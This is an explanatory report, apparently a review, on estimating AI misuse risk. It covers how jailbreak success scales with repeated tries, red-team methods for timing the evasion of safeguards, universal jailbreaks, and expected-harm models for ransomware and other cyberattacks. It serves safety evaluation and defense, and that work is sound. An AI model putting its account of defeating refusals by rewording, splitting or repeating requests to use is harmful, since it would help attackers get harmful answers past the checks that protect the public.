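Testing each request 1,000 times is expensive, so Feng and colleagues tried to predict ASR@1000 from 100 tries. They count the successes for each request and find the *α* and *β* that make those counts most likely. They then start from the measured rate at *n* tries and use only *α* to extend it:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@*n*)(*n*/N)^*α*

For example, if 60 percent of requests succeeded within 100 tries and *α* was 0.4, the share that had not succeeded would fall from 40 percent to about 16 percent at 1,000 tries, giving a predicted ASR@1000 of 84 percent.

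The test of SABER used 159 harmful requests and 12 combinations of three attack methods, two models and two automated judges. Each combination used 10,000 tries per request to establish the true rates and random samples of 100 to make predictions. SABER's predictions of ASR@1000 were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 points for the baseline method.

The baseline uses each request's observed success rate as its true rate, so it treats a request with no successes in 100 tries as impossible. But if the true rate is 1 in 500, there is an 82 percent chance that all 100 tries fail, and an 86 percent chance that at least one of 1,000 tries succeeds. SABER accounts for such requests by estimating from the whole set how many have rates that small.

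The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of tries, so a developer who tests only first tries may rank the wrong attack highest. The researchers tested an attack called ADV-LLM and a rival method against GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. The fitted curves imply that ADV-LLM succeeds on about 27 percent of first tries and its rival on about 15 percent. The rival was ahead by 15 tries, and at 1,000 tries it had succeeded on 93 percent of the requests, compared with 75 percent for ADV-LLM. More tries add little for ADV-LLM because its curve implies that most requests succeed on either almost every try or almost none.

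Nguyen and colleagues found a similar reversal between two other attacks on the open model Vicuna. One was 32 points ahead under the original settings and 50 points behind after the researchers limited both to five responses per request. That change also altered how one of the attacks searched, so the number of tries may not explain the whole reversal.

### How far the curve can be trusted

SABER has had one fairly successful test over a tenfold increase in tries. The test did not include the most expensive frontier models. The formula underestimated more often than it overestimated. The Beta distribution passed a statistical check in 9 of the 12 combinations. The researchers suggest that the other three failed because they had too many requests that almost always or almost never succeeded.

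Other researchers have found that the curve fits their data badly. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that success rates follow a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, which has fewer extremely resistant requests. The exponent then rises slowly with N instead of staying fixed, and attackers succeed on the last requests sooner than SABER predicts, which would be consistent with SABER's tendency to underestimate. Biroli used tests with up to 100 variations of each request to predict results at 10,000, a larger extrapolation than SABER's, but only on open models of modest size.

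In *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), some requests succeeded on nearly every try, while many never succeeded in 100, a pattern that neither curve seems likely to fit. The researchers fitted a version of SABER that allows some requests to be impossible, found that it failed even at 100 tries, and declined to predict beyond that. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that an attack can change the curve from a power law in the number of tries to a faster, exponential one. Biroli thinks this apparent switch could come from using a limited number of test requests.

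Whether some requests are truly impossible matters most for very persistent attackers. Feng and colleagues give a formula for this case, in which a fraction *π* of requests never succeeds:

ASR@N ≈ (1 − *π*)(1 − *C* N^(−*α*))

With the example values and *π* = 0.1, ASR@1000 is 80 percent instead of 89. At a million tries, the rate is 89 percent instead of 99. With only 100 tries per request, a developer can hardly distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 100,000 tries, but it would need to do so to promise protection against a state-level team.

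A judge's errors also add up over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly marks one safe answer in 1,000 as harmful, ASR@1 barely changes, but over 1,000 tries the judge will report at least one false success on 63 percent of the requests that never succeeded. In Feng and colleagues' experiment, ASR@1000 for the same attack on Llama-3.1-8B was 98 percent with one judge and 88 percent with the other. SABER predicts the success rate a given judge will report and cannot correct that judge's mistakes.

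Nguyen and colleagues show that judges can disagree widely about how often an attack succeeds. For one type of attack, a judge that only looked for stock refusal phrases counted 96.0 percent of cases as successes, while the judge that assessed the content counted 2.7 percent. The researchers read 50 of the final answers and found that 31 merely restated the request.

### Choosing the number of tries

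Even with a perfect curve, the analyst must still decide how many tries a real attacker would make. A curious user might stop after three, while someone with a script could run thousands overnight. Each attacker tier therefore needs a typical number of tries as well as a skill level.

Each try takes the attacker at least some time and slightly raises the chance of a ban. The standard success rate ignores this. As *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out, it counts a success the same whether it took one query or the attacker's whole budget. The paper proposes a score that gives less credit to successes that took more queries. This is a reasonable way to compare attacks, but a risk model needs the probability of success within a stated number of tries, with the attacker's time and ban risk counted separately.

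An operator can also limit N, the number of tries. If it bans accounts after ten suspicious queries and attackers cannot easily open new ones, the table's ASR@10 of 41 percent applies rather than the 89 percent for 1,000 tries. This could reduce successful attacks by more than half without making the model better at refusing. But an attacker with 100 accounts would still get 1,000 tries.

Testers with a fixed number of tries can either test more requests or make more tries per request. In simulations with 10,000 tries, Feng and colleagues got the most stable estimate of *α* from about 1,000 requests with ten tries each. Many red teams have only a few hundred test requests, so they would have to make more than ten tries on each to use the same total.

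Some attackers need an answer that works every time, for example to build a product around it. *The Great Pretender* (2026) proposes counting a request as broken only if every try succeeds. With the example values, the same attack on the same model would succeed on both of two tries for 2.4 percent of requests, and at least once in 100 tries for 73 percent.

### Attackers hidden in ordinary traffic

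So far every try has come from an attacker. On a public service, adversarial queries arrive mixed with benign traffic, and Feng and colleagues extend their formula to cover this. Let *p_h* be the harmful share, which is the adversarial share measured in queries. In the simplest version, all adversarial queries in a stream of N ask for the same thing. Each query in the stream then succeeds with probability *p_h θ*, and averaging over the Beta distribution gives, for large N,

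P(at least one success) ≈ 1 − *C* (N *p_h*)^(−*α*)

The formula is the same as before, with N *p_h*, the expected number of adversarial queries, in place of N. If one query in 10,000 is adversarial, a million queries contain about 100 adversarial ones. With *α* = 0.4 and *β* = 4, the chance of at least one success is about 73 percent. It rises to about 89 percent for ten million queries, which contain about 1,000 adversarial ones. In this model, adding benign queries does not lower the risk, although a larger benign share means fewer adversarial attempts in a given number of queries.

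The 73 percent is an average over possible requests. At least one of 100 tries will almost certainly succeed on an easy request, while all of them will almost certainly fail on a very hard one. An operator worried about one request would learn more by measuring that request's success rate.

Attackers on a real service want many different things. Feng and colleagues also treat the case in which each adversarial query concerns a new request, chosen at random. Their printed formula for it is 1 − (1 − *θ̄*)ᴺ, where *θ̄* is the mean success rate, *α*/(*α* + *β*). This leaves out *p_h* and so treats every query in the stream as an attack. Their stated assumptions imply

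P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − *p_h θ̄*)ᴺ

A stream of 10,000 queries with a harmful share of one in 10,000 contains one adversarial query on average, and that query has a 9 percent chance of success. The corrected formula gives about 9 percent for this stream, while the printed one, because of the omission, gives practically 100 percent.

| Queries in the stream | Adversarial queries expected | Chance of a success, all aimed at one request | Chance of a success, each aimed at a new request |
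|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 8% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 40% | 60% |
| 1 million | 100 | 73% | 99.99% |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 89% | practically 100% |

A set of 100 adversarial queries is more likely to produce at least one success when the queries cover different requests than when they all seek the same one, because some of the different requests will be easy. Varied requests are therefore worse for an operator who wants no harmful responses at all. But if a few requests account for most of the possible damage, repeated attempts at those requests may be the greater danger.

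In the extension, Feng and colleagues also assume that the judge never finds a harmful response to a benign prompt. This makes sense for estimating attackers' success, but it leaves out part of the service's total risk. If the invented service fails on one in a million benign queries, a million such queries produce one harmful response on average, and the chance of at least one is 63 percent. If those failures are independent of the attacks on a single request, the chance of at least one harmful response to any user is about 90 percent, compared with 73 percent from attackers alone.

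### From a harmful answer to a harmful act

All of these rates depend on a judge marking a response as harmful, which, as Nguyen and colleagues caution, does not establish that any harm took place. ASR@N also leaves out the difficulty of recognizing a success. In an experiment, the judge picks out the one success among 1,000 responses. A real attacker has to do this alone, and a novice may be unable to tell correct instructions from confident but wrong ones. An expert could tell, but is also less likely to need the answer. Repetition may therefore help novices less than the success rates suggest, at least when they can't easily test an answer. Code is an exception, because an attacker can run it to see whether it works.

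A harmful project may also need several answers. If it needs ten, and the attacker has an independent 73 percent chance of getting each one within 100 tries, the chance of getting all ten is about 4 percent. With 1,000 tries for each answer, that chance rises to about 30 percent. Extra tries could matter far more for a long project than for a single question, if the attacker has time to make them and avoids a ban.

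An attacker who gets an answer must still carry out the plan. Suppose that an attacker needs only one answer, that half of the answers are usable, and that one in 20 attackers with a usable answer completes the act. Raising the success rate from 73 to 89 percent, which takes ten times as many tries, then raises the share of attackers who do harm from about 1.8 to 2.2 percent. Red-team tests can measure only the success rate. Estimating the other two probabilities requires evidence about people, such as trials in which volunteers attempt a task with and without a model, and about how much of an attacker's time goes into getting past safeguards.

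## The uplift model in a safety case for misuse safeguards

Safeguards rarely make misuse impossible, but they can slow it down. Someone who spends half of each day looking for ways around a model's refusals has only the other half for the harmful project. Clymer and colleagues, whose definition of a misuse attempt was used earlier, built their uplift model on this idea. They measure how long safeguards delay a red team, then estimate how much harm an AI assistant with those safeguards would add in a year.

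The uplift model is part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), and the aerospace and car industries use them too. A safety case usually breaks a general claim into narrower ones and supports those with evidence.

Clymer and colleagues write on behalf of a hypothetical developer, which claims that its assistant does not raise the risk from some class of threats above a threshold. The developer argues that the assistant could raise the risk above the threshold only by helping novices make a dangerous pathogen, that its safeguards and policies keep that risk below the threshold, and that the safeguards will stay in place. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) worked on the paper with MIT and two AI safety organisations,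 Redwood Research and MATS. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the approach as one way, though not the only one, to turn red-team results into decisions about releasing a model.

The argument concerns deliberate misuse, so it leaves out benign failures by design. A wrong drug dose given to an ordinary user adds nothing to the estimate, however often it happens. The model covers only part of the mixture formula's adversarial term and does not include the query volume *V* or the benign failure rate *r*. To estimate total expected harm, a developer would have to add harm from ordinary use, other kinds of misuse and more skilled attacker tiers.

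### What goes into the model

The model counts misuse attempts rather than queries. In the table, "pre" means the assistant before the developer adds safeguards, and "post" means the assistant with them.

| Input | Meaning | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Expected number of attempts per year | Experts on the threat |
| *D* | Expected damage per successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
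| *T* | Time an actor invests in an attempt, which varies between actors | Experts on the threat |
| *p_none(t)* | Chance of success after time *t* without the assistant | Experts on the threat |
| *p_pre(t)* | Chance of success after time *t* with the unprotected assistant | The same experts, using tests of the model's dangerous capabilities |
| *Q* | Harmful requests per day that a novice makes to the unprotected assistant | The same experts, using the same tests |
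| *E(r)* | Total time it takes to evade the safeguards for *r* requests | The red team |

Only *E(r)* comes from testing the safeguards. The two success curves are probably the hardest inputs to estimate, because nobody can ethically run the real project to see how often it works. Experts instead have indirect evidence, such as a trial described in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, in which people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with an unprotected version of Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent on average, and those with only the internet scored 25 percent, but all the participants made critical errors. A plan that scores two and a half times as high isn't necessarily two and a half times as likely to work, so the experts must still guess how the scores relate to *p_pre* and *p_none*.

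### How a red team measures evasion time

The developer first assembles the harmful requests that a novice would make at each stage of the project, in realistic proportions. It hides them from the people who build the safeguards, who might otherwise tune the safeguards to those particular requests. Testers then try to get the information, and may reword a request, split it into parts, or combine pieces of answers from several conversations. A grader scores each submission from 0 to 1 on how helpful it is compared with the unprotected assistant's answer, and a tester moves on to the next request after a high enough score. The total time this takes for *r* requests gives *E(r)*.

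Several features of the test should make the testers faster than real novices, so that the developer does not overestimate its safeguards. The testers may start with the easiest requests, whereas a novice needs answers in a certain order. They can make one submission every five minutes and learn their score each time, whereas a novice may lose weeks to a wrong answer. The developer hires people with a record of evading safeguards, pays them bonuses for success, and lets them use whatever a novice could, including jailbreaks sold on black markets. They must not own shares in the company, because they might then profit from finding nothing.

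The developer fixes newly found weaknesses every 24 hours, but a tester with a universal jailbreak could fulfil every request in that time. A real novice would use only a few answers before returning to the rest of the project. During the test, the developer therefore also fixes weaknesses whenever a tester has fulfilled three requests, which favours the safeguards. The developer measures the delay from account bans in a separate exercise, and experts adjust the result for illegal ways around bans that the testers cannot try.

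### From lost time to added harm

The yearly risk is the number of attempts times the damage per success times the average chance of success:

*R* = *a D* ∫ *p(t) f(t) dt*

Here *f(t)* describes how common each investment of time is, and the integral averages the chance of success over all of them. The calculation uses a different success curve *p(t)* for each situation. Uplift is the difference between the risk with the protected assistant and the risk without any assistant:

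*U* = *R*(post) − *R*(none)

The red team's measurement determines the success curve for the protected assistant:

*p_post*(*r*/*Q* + *E(r)*) = *p_pre*(*r*/*Q*)

Without safeguards, an actor who makes *Q* requests a day needs *r*/*Q* days to make *r* requests. With safeguards, the same requests take an additional *E(r)* days and give the actor exactly as much progress. The safeguards therefore delay the actor without reducing what the actor can eventually achieve.

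The paper's printed equation for *R*(none) uses *p_pre*, the success curve with the unprotected assistant. This is almost certainly a slip, because the definitions require *p_none*, which appears in none of the printed equations. An analyst using the printed version would subtract the risk with the unprotected assistant. If safeguards only slow people down, the result could never be positive, so every assistant would seem to reduce harm.

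In an invented example, there are 20 attempts a year, each success causes 1,000 deaths, and every actor works for 60 days on an attempt. Each day of work adds 0.0001 to the chance of success without the assistant and 0.0005 with it. Unaided actors then succeed 0.6 percent of the time, so the expected number of deaths is 20 × 1,000 × 0.006 = 120 a year. With an unprotected assistant, they succeed 3 percent of the time, and the expected number is 600 a year.

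If evading the safeguards doubles the time an actor needs, 60 days of effort produce only 30 days of progress. The chance of success falls to 1.5 percent and expected deaths fall to 300. The safeguards cut the uplift from 480 deaths a year to 180. With the misprinted equation, the uplift would be 300 − 600 = −300.

People will also differ in how long they take to evade safeguards, which is why Clymer and colleagues treat *E(r)* as a random variable. A developer who used only the average delay could badly underestimate the number of deaths. Suppose half the actors get around the safeguards immediately and the other half need ten times as long as they would without safeguards. The average actor needs 5.5 times as long. If that delay applied to everyone, it would leave about 11 days of progress and 109 expected deaths, fewer than without the assistant. But the fast half alone accounts for 300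 deaths a year, because they succeed 3 percent of the time. The developer has to calculate each group's chance of success first and then take the average.

### When the formula puts risk below the baseline

If evasion takes nine-tenths of everyone's time, only six days of progress remain, the chance of success is 0.3 percent, and the expected number of deaths is 60. The uplift is then −60, as if releasing the assistant saved 60 lives a year. The uplift is negative because the formula assumes that actors keep using a tool that slows them down. An actor who noticed the delay would work without the assistant.

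In this example, the assistant makes work five times as productive, so it stops being worth using when evasion takes more than four-fifths of an actor's time. A simple fix is to use the higher of the actor's chances of success with and without the protected assistant, so that the uplift cannot fall below zero.

| Situation | Chance of success per attempt | Expected deaths per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
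| No assistant | 0.6% | 120 | 0 |
| Unprotected assistant | 3% | 600 | 480 |
| Evasion takes half the time | 1.5% | 300 | 180 |
| Evasion takes nine-tenths of the time, formula as written | 0.3% | 60 | −60 |
| The same, but actors stop using the assistant | 0.6% | 120 | 0 |

The simple repair can still understate the risk, because actors might use the assistant for only part of the project. Suppose safeguards only double the time needed for the first ten days' worth of help, but make further help take ten times as long. After 60 days, an actor's chance of success would be 0.7 percent if they used the assistant throughout, 0.6 percent if they never used it, and 0.9 percent if they used it for only the first 20 days. The uplift would be 20 deaths a year under the simple repair, but 60 if everyone switched at the right moment. A better repair is to assume that each day actors use whichever method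 gives them faster progress.

Real actors will not always know which method is faster. Some may waste weeks on the safeguarded assistant before giving up, which would reduce their chance of success. A developer would be unwise to claim credit for this reduction, since it depends on attackers making mistakes.

Recent measurements show how much a delay's effect depends on how often the actor faces it. AISI reports that its testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, but finding one for biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time on one model as on another released six months earlier. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

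Suppose finding a jailbreak used to take ten minutes and now takes 400, and that the actors in the example work eight hours a day and search as fast as AISI's experts. If one jailbreak lasted for the whole project, the actors would lose less than a day out of 60, and expected deaths would fall only from 600 to about 592. If the developer blocked each jailbreak overnight, the actors would spend 400 minutes of every day searching and have 80 left, so they would do better without the assistant. Novices would presumably search more slowly than experts, but they wouldn't need to search at all if somebody published a working jailbreak.

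### Which assumptions err on the safe side

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the uplift model. They acknowledge that some are false but say a developer can make all of them conservative, meaning likely to overstate the risk.

| Assumption | How it could understate the risk | A more cautious choice |
|---|---|---|
| Novices can succeed only if they invest at least two weeks | A shorter project works | Include shorter attempts in *a* and *T* |
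| A fixed number of attempts occurs each year, spread evenly | The assistant attracts people who would not otherwise have tried | Use a higher *a* for the risk with the assistant |
| Attempts are independent | Several succeed together, so one year is far worse than the average | Estimate the harm in a bad year as well |
| The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes | It helps actors cause more damage when they succeed | Use a higher *D* for the risk with the assistant |
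| Actors make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards | They concentrate on requests that are easy to get answered | Let testers choose the order and wording |
| Actors make a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from more | More requests would speed up the project | Try several values of *Q* |

The equations use the same number of attempts, *a*, with and without the assistant, so raising *a* in both terms does not fully account for attempts that the assistant adds. Suppose the protected assistant in the example increases attempts from 20 to 30 a year, and evasion takes half of everyone's time. The risk is then 450 deaths a year with the assistant and still 120 without it, an uplift of 330. A developer who cautiously used 30 in both terms would get only 450 − 180 = 270, because the baseline would include harm from ten attempts that would not have happened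 without the assistant.

As in the mixture formula, links between attempts do not by themselves change the expected harm, but a shared jailbreak does if it also raises the average chance of success.

Clymer and colleagues recommend using an upper bound for *Q* to keep the estimate conservative. This is cautious in the red-team exercise, where a higher *Q* lets testers get more answers out of each jailbreak before the developer fixes the weakness. In the equation for *p_post*, however, a higher *Q* can make the estimate of harm too low. Suppose that evading the safeguards takes a third of a day per request. At three requests a day, every day of progress requires another day of evasion, as in the example where the expected number of deaths is 300. If the developer assumed six requests a day, every day of progress would require two days of evasion, and the estimate would fall to 200. If novices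 needed only one answer a day, the correct figure would be 450.

The two-week minimum matters because the safeguards reduce risk by causing repeated delays. For biological weapons, Anthropic similarly assumes that a non-expert would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so it worries most about jailbreaks that work for many queries without making the answers much worse. It admits that it cannot confidently rule out somebody getting a detailed plan in one session and carrying it out without further help. In that case, a delay of a few hours would barely affect a project that lasts months.

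### A universal jailbreak after release

A risk estimate made before release can quickly become too low, because many more people can look for jailbreaks once the assistant is public. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red team working during deployment. If the team's results imply that risk will exceed the threshold, the developer has a month to improve the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

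Clymer and colleagues simulated the sudden failure of all safeguards to check whether a month is fast enough. In the simulation, novices start their projects at random times, and a universal jailbreak appears after the assistant has been available for a while. Anyone in the middle of a project keeps their progress and continues at the speed of someone with an unprotected assistant. At first, few projects benefit from the jailbreak for their full length, so the yearly rate of harm rises gradually before it levels off. Averaged over many runs with example parameters, the risk took three months to cross the threshold, so a month was fast enough in that case.

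The same calculation gives a worse result for the invented example, where the uplift crosses the threshold before the month runs out. Suppose evasion takes half of everyone's time until the jailbreak appears, and the threshold is an uplift of 300 deaths a year. A project that ends *d* days after the jailbreak has had *d* days at full speed and 60 − *d* at half speed. The uplift rises steadily from 180 when *d* is 0 to 480 when *d* is 60. It reaches the threshold on day 24 and is 330 by day 30, when the month ends.

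Blocking the jailbreak on day 30 would not lower the risk immediately, because the actors would keep what they had learned. Every project that ended in the next 30 days would still have had 30 fast days, so the uplift would stay at 330 until day 60. It would fall below the threshold after day 66 and return to 180 only on day 90. If each project took 180 days instead of 60, with the same overall chances of success, the uplift would take 72 days to reach the threshold. The safety margin therefore comes largely from the length of each project, which the developer has to estimate and cannot control.

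The simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people try. If the jailbreak doubled the number of new projects in the 60-day example, the uplift would still cross the threshold on day 24, because none of the additional projects would have finished yet. But if nobody fixed the problem, the uplift would eventually reach 1,080 instead of 480. The simulation also assumes that the jailbroken assistant is as helpful as one without safeguards, which errs on the safe side. In limited tests, Anthropic found that most jailbreaks of its own safeguards made the answers worse, sometimes much worse.

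Clymer and colleagues call their uplift model a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. They think it is generally more helpful than no model, but recommend caution when a safety case depends heavily on its details. Choosing pessimistic values for every parameter would cause frequent false alarms and burden companies unnecessarily. They leave open how to handle threats that someone could carry out within days, since a developer probably could not respond in time.

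### How the claims compare with practice

In its February report, Anthropic makes a similar argument about its own models, but mostly in words. It judges their contribution to catastrophic risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons to be "very low but not negligible" and does not calculate an expected number of deaths. The report does include one figure that could be used in a model like this, Anthropic's earlier prediction that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on no more than one day in every five to ten.

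In the invented example, suppose actors could use the assistant freely on those days and not at all on others. With access one day in five, they would have 12 assisted days and 48 unaided ones, for an uplift of 96 deaths a year, or 20 percent of the uplift from an unprotected assistant. With access one day in ten, the uplift would be 48 deaths a year, or 10 percent. These estimates would be too high if an interrupted project gained little from occasional help, and much too low if a single session gave actors all the help they needed.

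As of February, Anthropic knew of no such jailbreak that had become public in more than six months. It had learned of others privately, through red teams and a programme that pays outside researchers up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Fixing these took longer than the company had hoped, and it was still working on the most recent one. A developer that promised to fix problems within a month would need better evidence that it could.

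The claim that safeguards will stay in place also needs stronger evidence than Clymer and colleagues' example provides. The hypothetical developer points to its own commitments and to the lack of outsiders who seem willing and able to remove the safeguards. But a company can leave its own safeguards off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers did not run on contractors' conversations for eleven months, until April 2026. The February risk assessment fell within that period. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so the additional risk may have been small, but neither piece of evidence would have revealed the gap.

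Several other claims in the example rest on expert judgment alone. For instance, the only evidence that experts chose cautious values for the model's inputs is an expert assessment. Feakins and colleagues criticise a different AI safety case for attaching evidence directly to a claim without an argument connecting the two, and the same objection applies here.

They also object that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. They argue that aircraft engines are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not just because the engines pass tests at the end. Clymer and colleagues' example partly meets this objection, since testing continues after release, but its main argument starts with a model that already has dangerous knowledge.

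Removing dangerous material from the training data could also lower the estimate. Suppose it halved what each day of work with the unprotected assistant adds to the chance of success, from 0.0005 to 0.00025. The expected number of deaths would fall from 600 to 300 a year, the same reduction as when evasion takes half of everyone's time, but a jailbreak could not restore knowledge that the model never learned. Clymer and colleagues mention this option in an appendix and consider its effectiveness an open question, because much of the dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses.

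## Expected-harm models for cyber and biological misuse

Clymer and colleagues leave it to experts to estimate the number of misuse attempts, their chance of success and the damage they do. SaferAI has tried to build such estimates for cyberattacks out of smaller pieces. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* presents nine models, all with the same four factors:

expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

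To find the uplift, the SaferAI team calculates this product twice, first assuming that attackers get no real benefit from AI, then assuming that they have full use of a capable model. The team measures all damage in dollars, even for attacks that might also injure people.

Murray and colleagues developed the general method and have tested it mostly on cyberattacks, though they also intend it for biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control over AI systems. Their models trace events from a cause to a harm, unlike a safety case, which lays out the steps of an argument.

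### Nine kinds of attack

The team described each attack by its attacker, target and method. It kept combinations that were realistic, common in the past and likely to become easier with AI. It classified attackers on a RAND scale of operational capacity (OC), which runs from amateurs with a few days and up to $1,000 (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5).

| Attackers | Attack | Expected harm with 2025 AI, compared with none |
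|---|---|---|
| Amateurs (OC1) | Redirecting invoice payments after a phishing email | Higher |
| Gangs of one to three (OC2) | Stealing data with bought passwords and demanding money | Higher |
| Gangs of one to three (OC2) | Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
| Gangs of about ten (OC3) | Flooding a company's website with traffic | Higher |
| Gangs of about ten (OC3) | Ransomware at small and medium firms | Higher |
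| Gangs of about ten (OC3) | Ransomware at large firms | Lower |
| Leading cyber institutions (OC4) | Sabotage of a regional electricity company | Higher |
| Leading cyber institutions (OC4) | Sabotage of a major electricity company | Higher |
| Top state teams (OC5) | Stealing designs from a weapons manufacturer | Lower |

The nine estimates do not add up to the total risk from cybercrime, because the team often had to narrow a scenario to make it precise enough to estimate. Covering most of the field would take many more models.

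### A ransomware estimate, step by step

The team published its full calculation for one baseline, the $102 million estimate for ransomware at small and medium firms. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. In this scenario, the gang also steals the files and threatens to publish them.

To estimate the number of gangs, the team started with about 700 affiliates, criminals who use ransomware that somebody else develops. It assumed that 200 of them were gangs of about ten people and that 40 percent of these gangs attacked firms of the right size. It then assumed that 40 percent of the remaining 80 both stole and encrypted files, and that 29 percent of that group broke in through a flaw in public-facing software. That leaves about nine gangs, which the team rounded to ten, with a plausible range from 1 to 40.

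The number of attempts is less certain. A gang of ten has time for about 150 attacks a year. Counts of past victims suggested 350, and a gang that wanted one ransom a month to keep its members motivated would need 400. The team settled on 200, giving most weight to working time. The two higher figures assume that about 10 percent of attacks succeed. At the model's own success rate of 6.4 percent, those figures would rise to about 550 and 625.

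The victim counts also leave unclear whether an affiliate is one person or a gang. LockBit, a large ransomware business, had about 190 affiliates, with three victims a year for each. The team treated three or four successes a year as one person's output and multiplied by ten to get a gang's output, although elsewhere the model counts a whole gang as one affiliate. Court cases against two LockBit affiliates support the team's reading, since each man had carried out at least four to six attacks a year. But if a whole gang has only three or four successes a year, the victim counts imply 35 attempts a year instead of 350, which would cut the expected damage from $102 million to about $18 million.

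To estimate the chance of success, the team split the attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. The attack succeeds only if the gang completes every step.

| Step | What the gang must do | Best estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Get into the firm's network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Execution | Run its own code there | 50% | 20–90% |
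| Privilege escalation | Gain an administrator's powers | 70% | 25–90% |
| Discovery | Find valuable files and backups | 85% | 70–95% |
| Lateral movement | Reach the firm's other computers | 65% | 50–80% |
| Collection | Gather the files | 90% | 75–95% |
| Command and control | Stay in contact with its software | 90% | 80–100% |
| Exfiltration | Copy the files out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Impact | Encrypt the firm's data | 80% | 60–90% |

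Each percentage in the table assumes success at the previous step, so the team can multiply them to get an overall chance of success of 6.4 percent. If AI raised the chance of initial access from 60 to 90 percent, the overall chance would rise to 9.6 percent, while perfecting a step that already works 90 percent of the time would raise it only to 7.1 percent.

A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000, including $650,000 for recovery. The other $165,000 is the ransom averaged over all victims, since about 30 percent pay and the average payment is $550,000.

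The team checked its ransom figure against a published estimate of $813 million in ransoms worldwide for 2024. Ten gangs would collect about $20 million a year. If all of the roughly 3,000 people in the business earned as much per person, the worldwide total would be $600 million, which is reasonably close to the estimate. This check covers only the ransoms, which make up a fifth of the damage.

### From benchmark scores to crimes

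To estimate what AI adds, the team linked a model's scores on two benchmarks to the factors in the formula. Cybench is a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench is a set of real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. For a given task, an expert assumes that attackers have an AI able to solve it and all easier tasks, then estimates a factor such as the chance that a gang gets into a firm's network.

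SaferAI invited 43 cybersecurity experts to take part, and nine agreed. They followed a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, discuss their reasons and then estimate again. Each expert assessed ten factors at five levels of AI ability, making 50 cases. For each case, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence in that range.

Their reasons were often about business. Some doubted that AI would create many new gangs, because the main barrier to becoming an affiliate is not technical; LockBit, for instance, demanded a deposit of one bitcoin. Others expected newcomers to use old ransomware code and work alone. Several thought that automation would allow many more attacks, but others questioned whether a gang would want the attention those attacks would bring.

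Collecting estimates from human experts took so much of their time that the team did it for only the ransomware scenario, one of nine. For the others, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, simulated five experts with different backgrounds, and a human expert then checked for implausible values. The team also ran the simulation on the ransomware scenario, where the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human ones on average. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of gangs, were up to 70 percent lower. The resulting estimates of total uplift sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

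Both the human and the simulated experts made obvious mistakes. One human expert gave a value for attackers with AI that was a third of the baseline value for attackers without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the baseline. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI, even though it could do everything the weaker one could.

The team needed another rough conversion to turn a real model's score into one of these levels of ability. OpenAI's o3 had found five of BountyBench's 47 flaws, which the team ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st from easiest to hardest. These ranks add up to 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would take the total past 113, so the team treated o3 as able to find the 14 easiest flaws and nothing harder. This method counts 12 flaws that o3 had missed and leaves out the three hardest ones it had found.

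Some benchmarks also had little to do with the factor they were used to estimate. The team used Cybench, which tests hacking and cryptography, to predict success in ransom negotiations. The team's scores date from October 2025, and the highest Cybench score among them was 55 percent. By July 2026 the best models were solving about 93 percent of Cybench tasks, and Anterola and colleagues rejected it as an indicator because it could no longer distinguish between strong models.

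### What the nine models found

AI at its 2025 level raised expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected harm from phishing by amateurs rose most, because the simulated experts thought AI was already good at researching victims and writing personal emails. The increase did not vary consistently with the attackers' skill. An AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks would raise expected harm further.

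The two decreases are probably due in part to the estimation method. The simulated experts did argue that a 2025 model could mislead elite attackers and slow them down. But they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and this lowers an average even when the best guess stays the same. For quantities, the team's formula for the average is

average = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) / 6

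If the estimated number of gangs ranges from 1 to 40 with a best guess of 10, the average is 13.5. Narrowing the range to between 8 and 12, with the same best guess, lowers the average to 10, a drop of 26 percent. With the same proportional drop in all four factors, expected harm would appear to fall by 70 percent.

The team also asked which factor was responsible for the changes. Because the model multiplies its factors, their contributions can be compared fairly on a logarithmic scale. Suppose AI multiplied the number of actors by 1.5, attempts by 1.2, the chance of success by 2 and damage by 1.1. Expected harm would be almost four times as high, and the higher chance of success would account for half of the increase on that scale. No single factor contributed the most in all nine models. The number of attempts was never the largest contributor, which the simulated experts attributed to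 the risk of arrest and a shortage of infrastructure.

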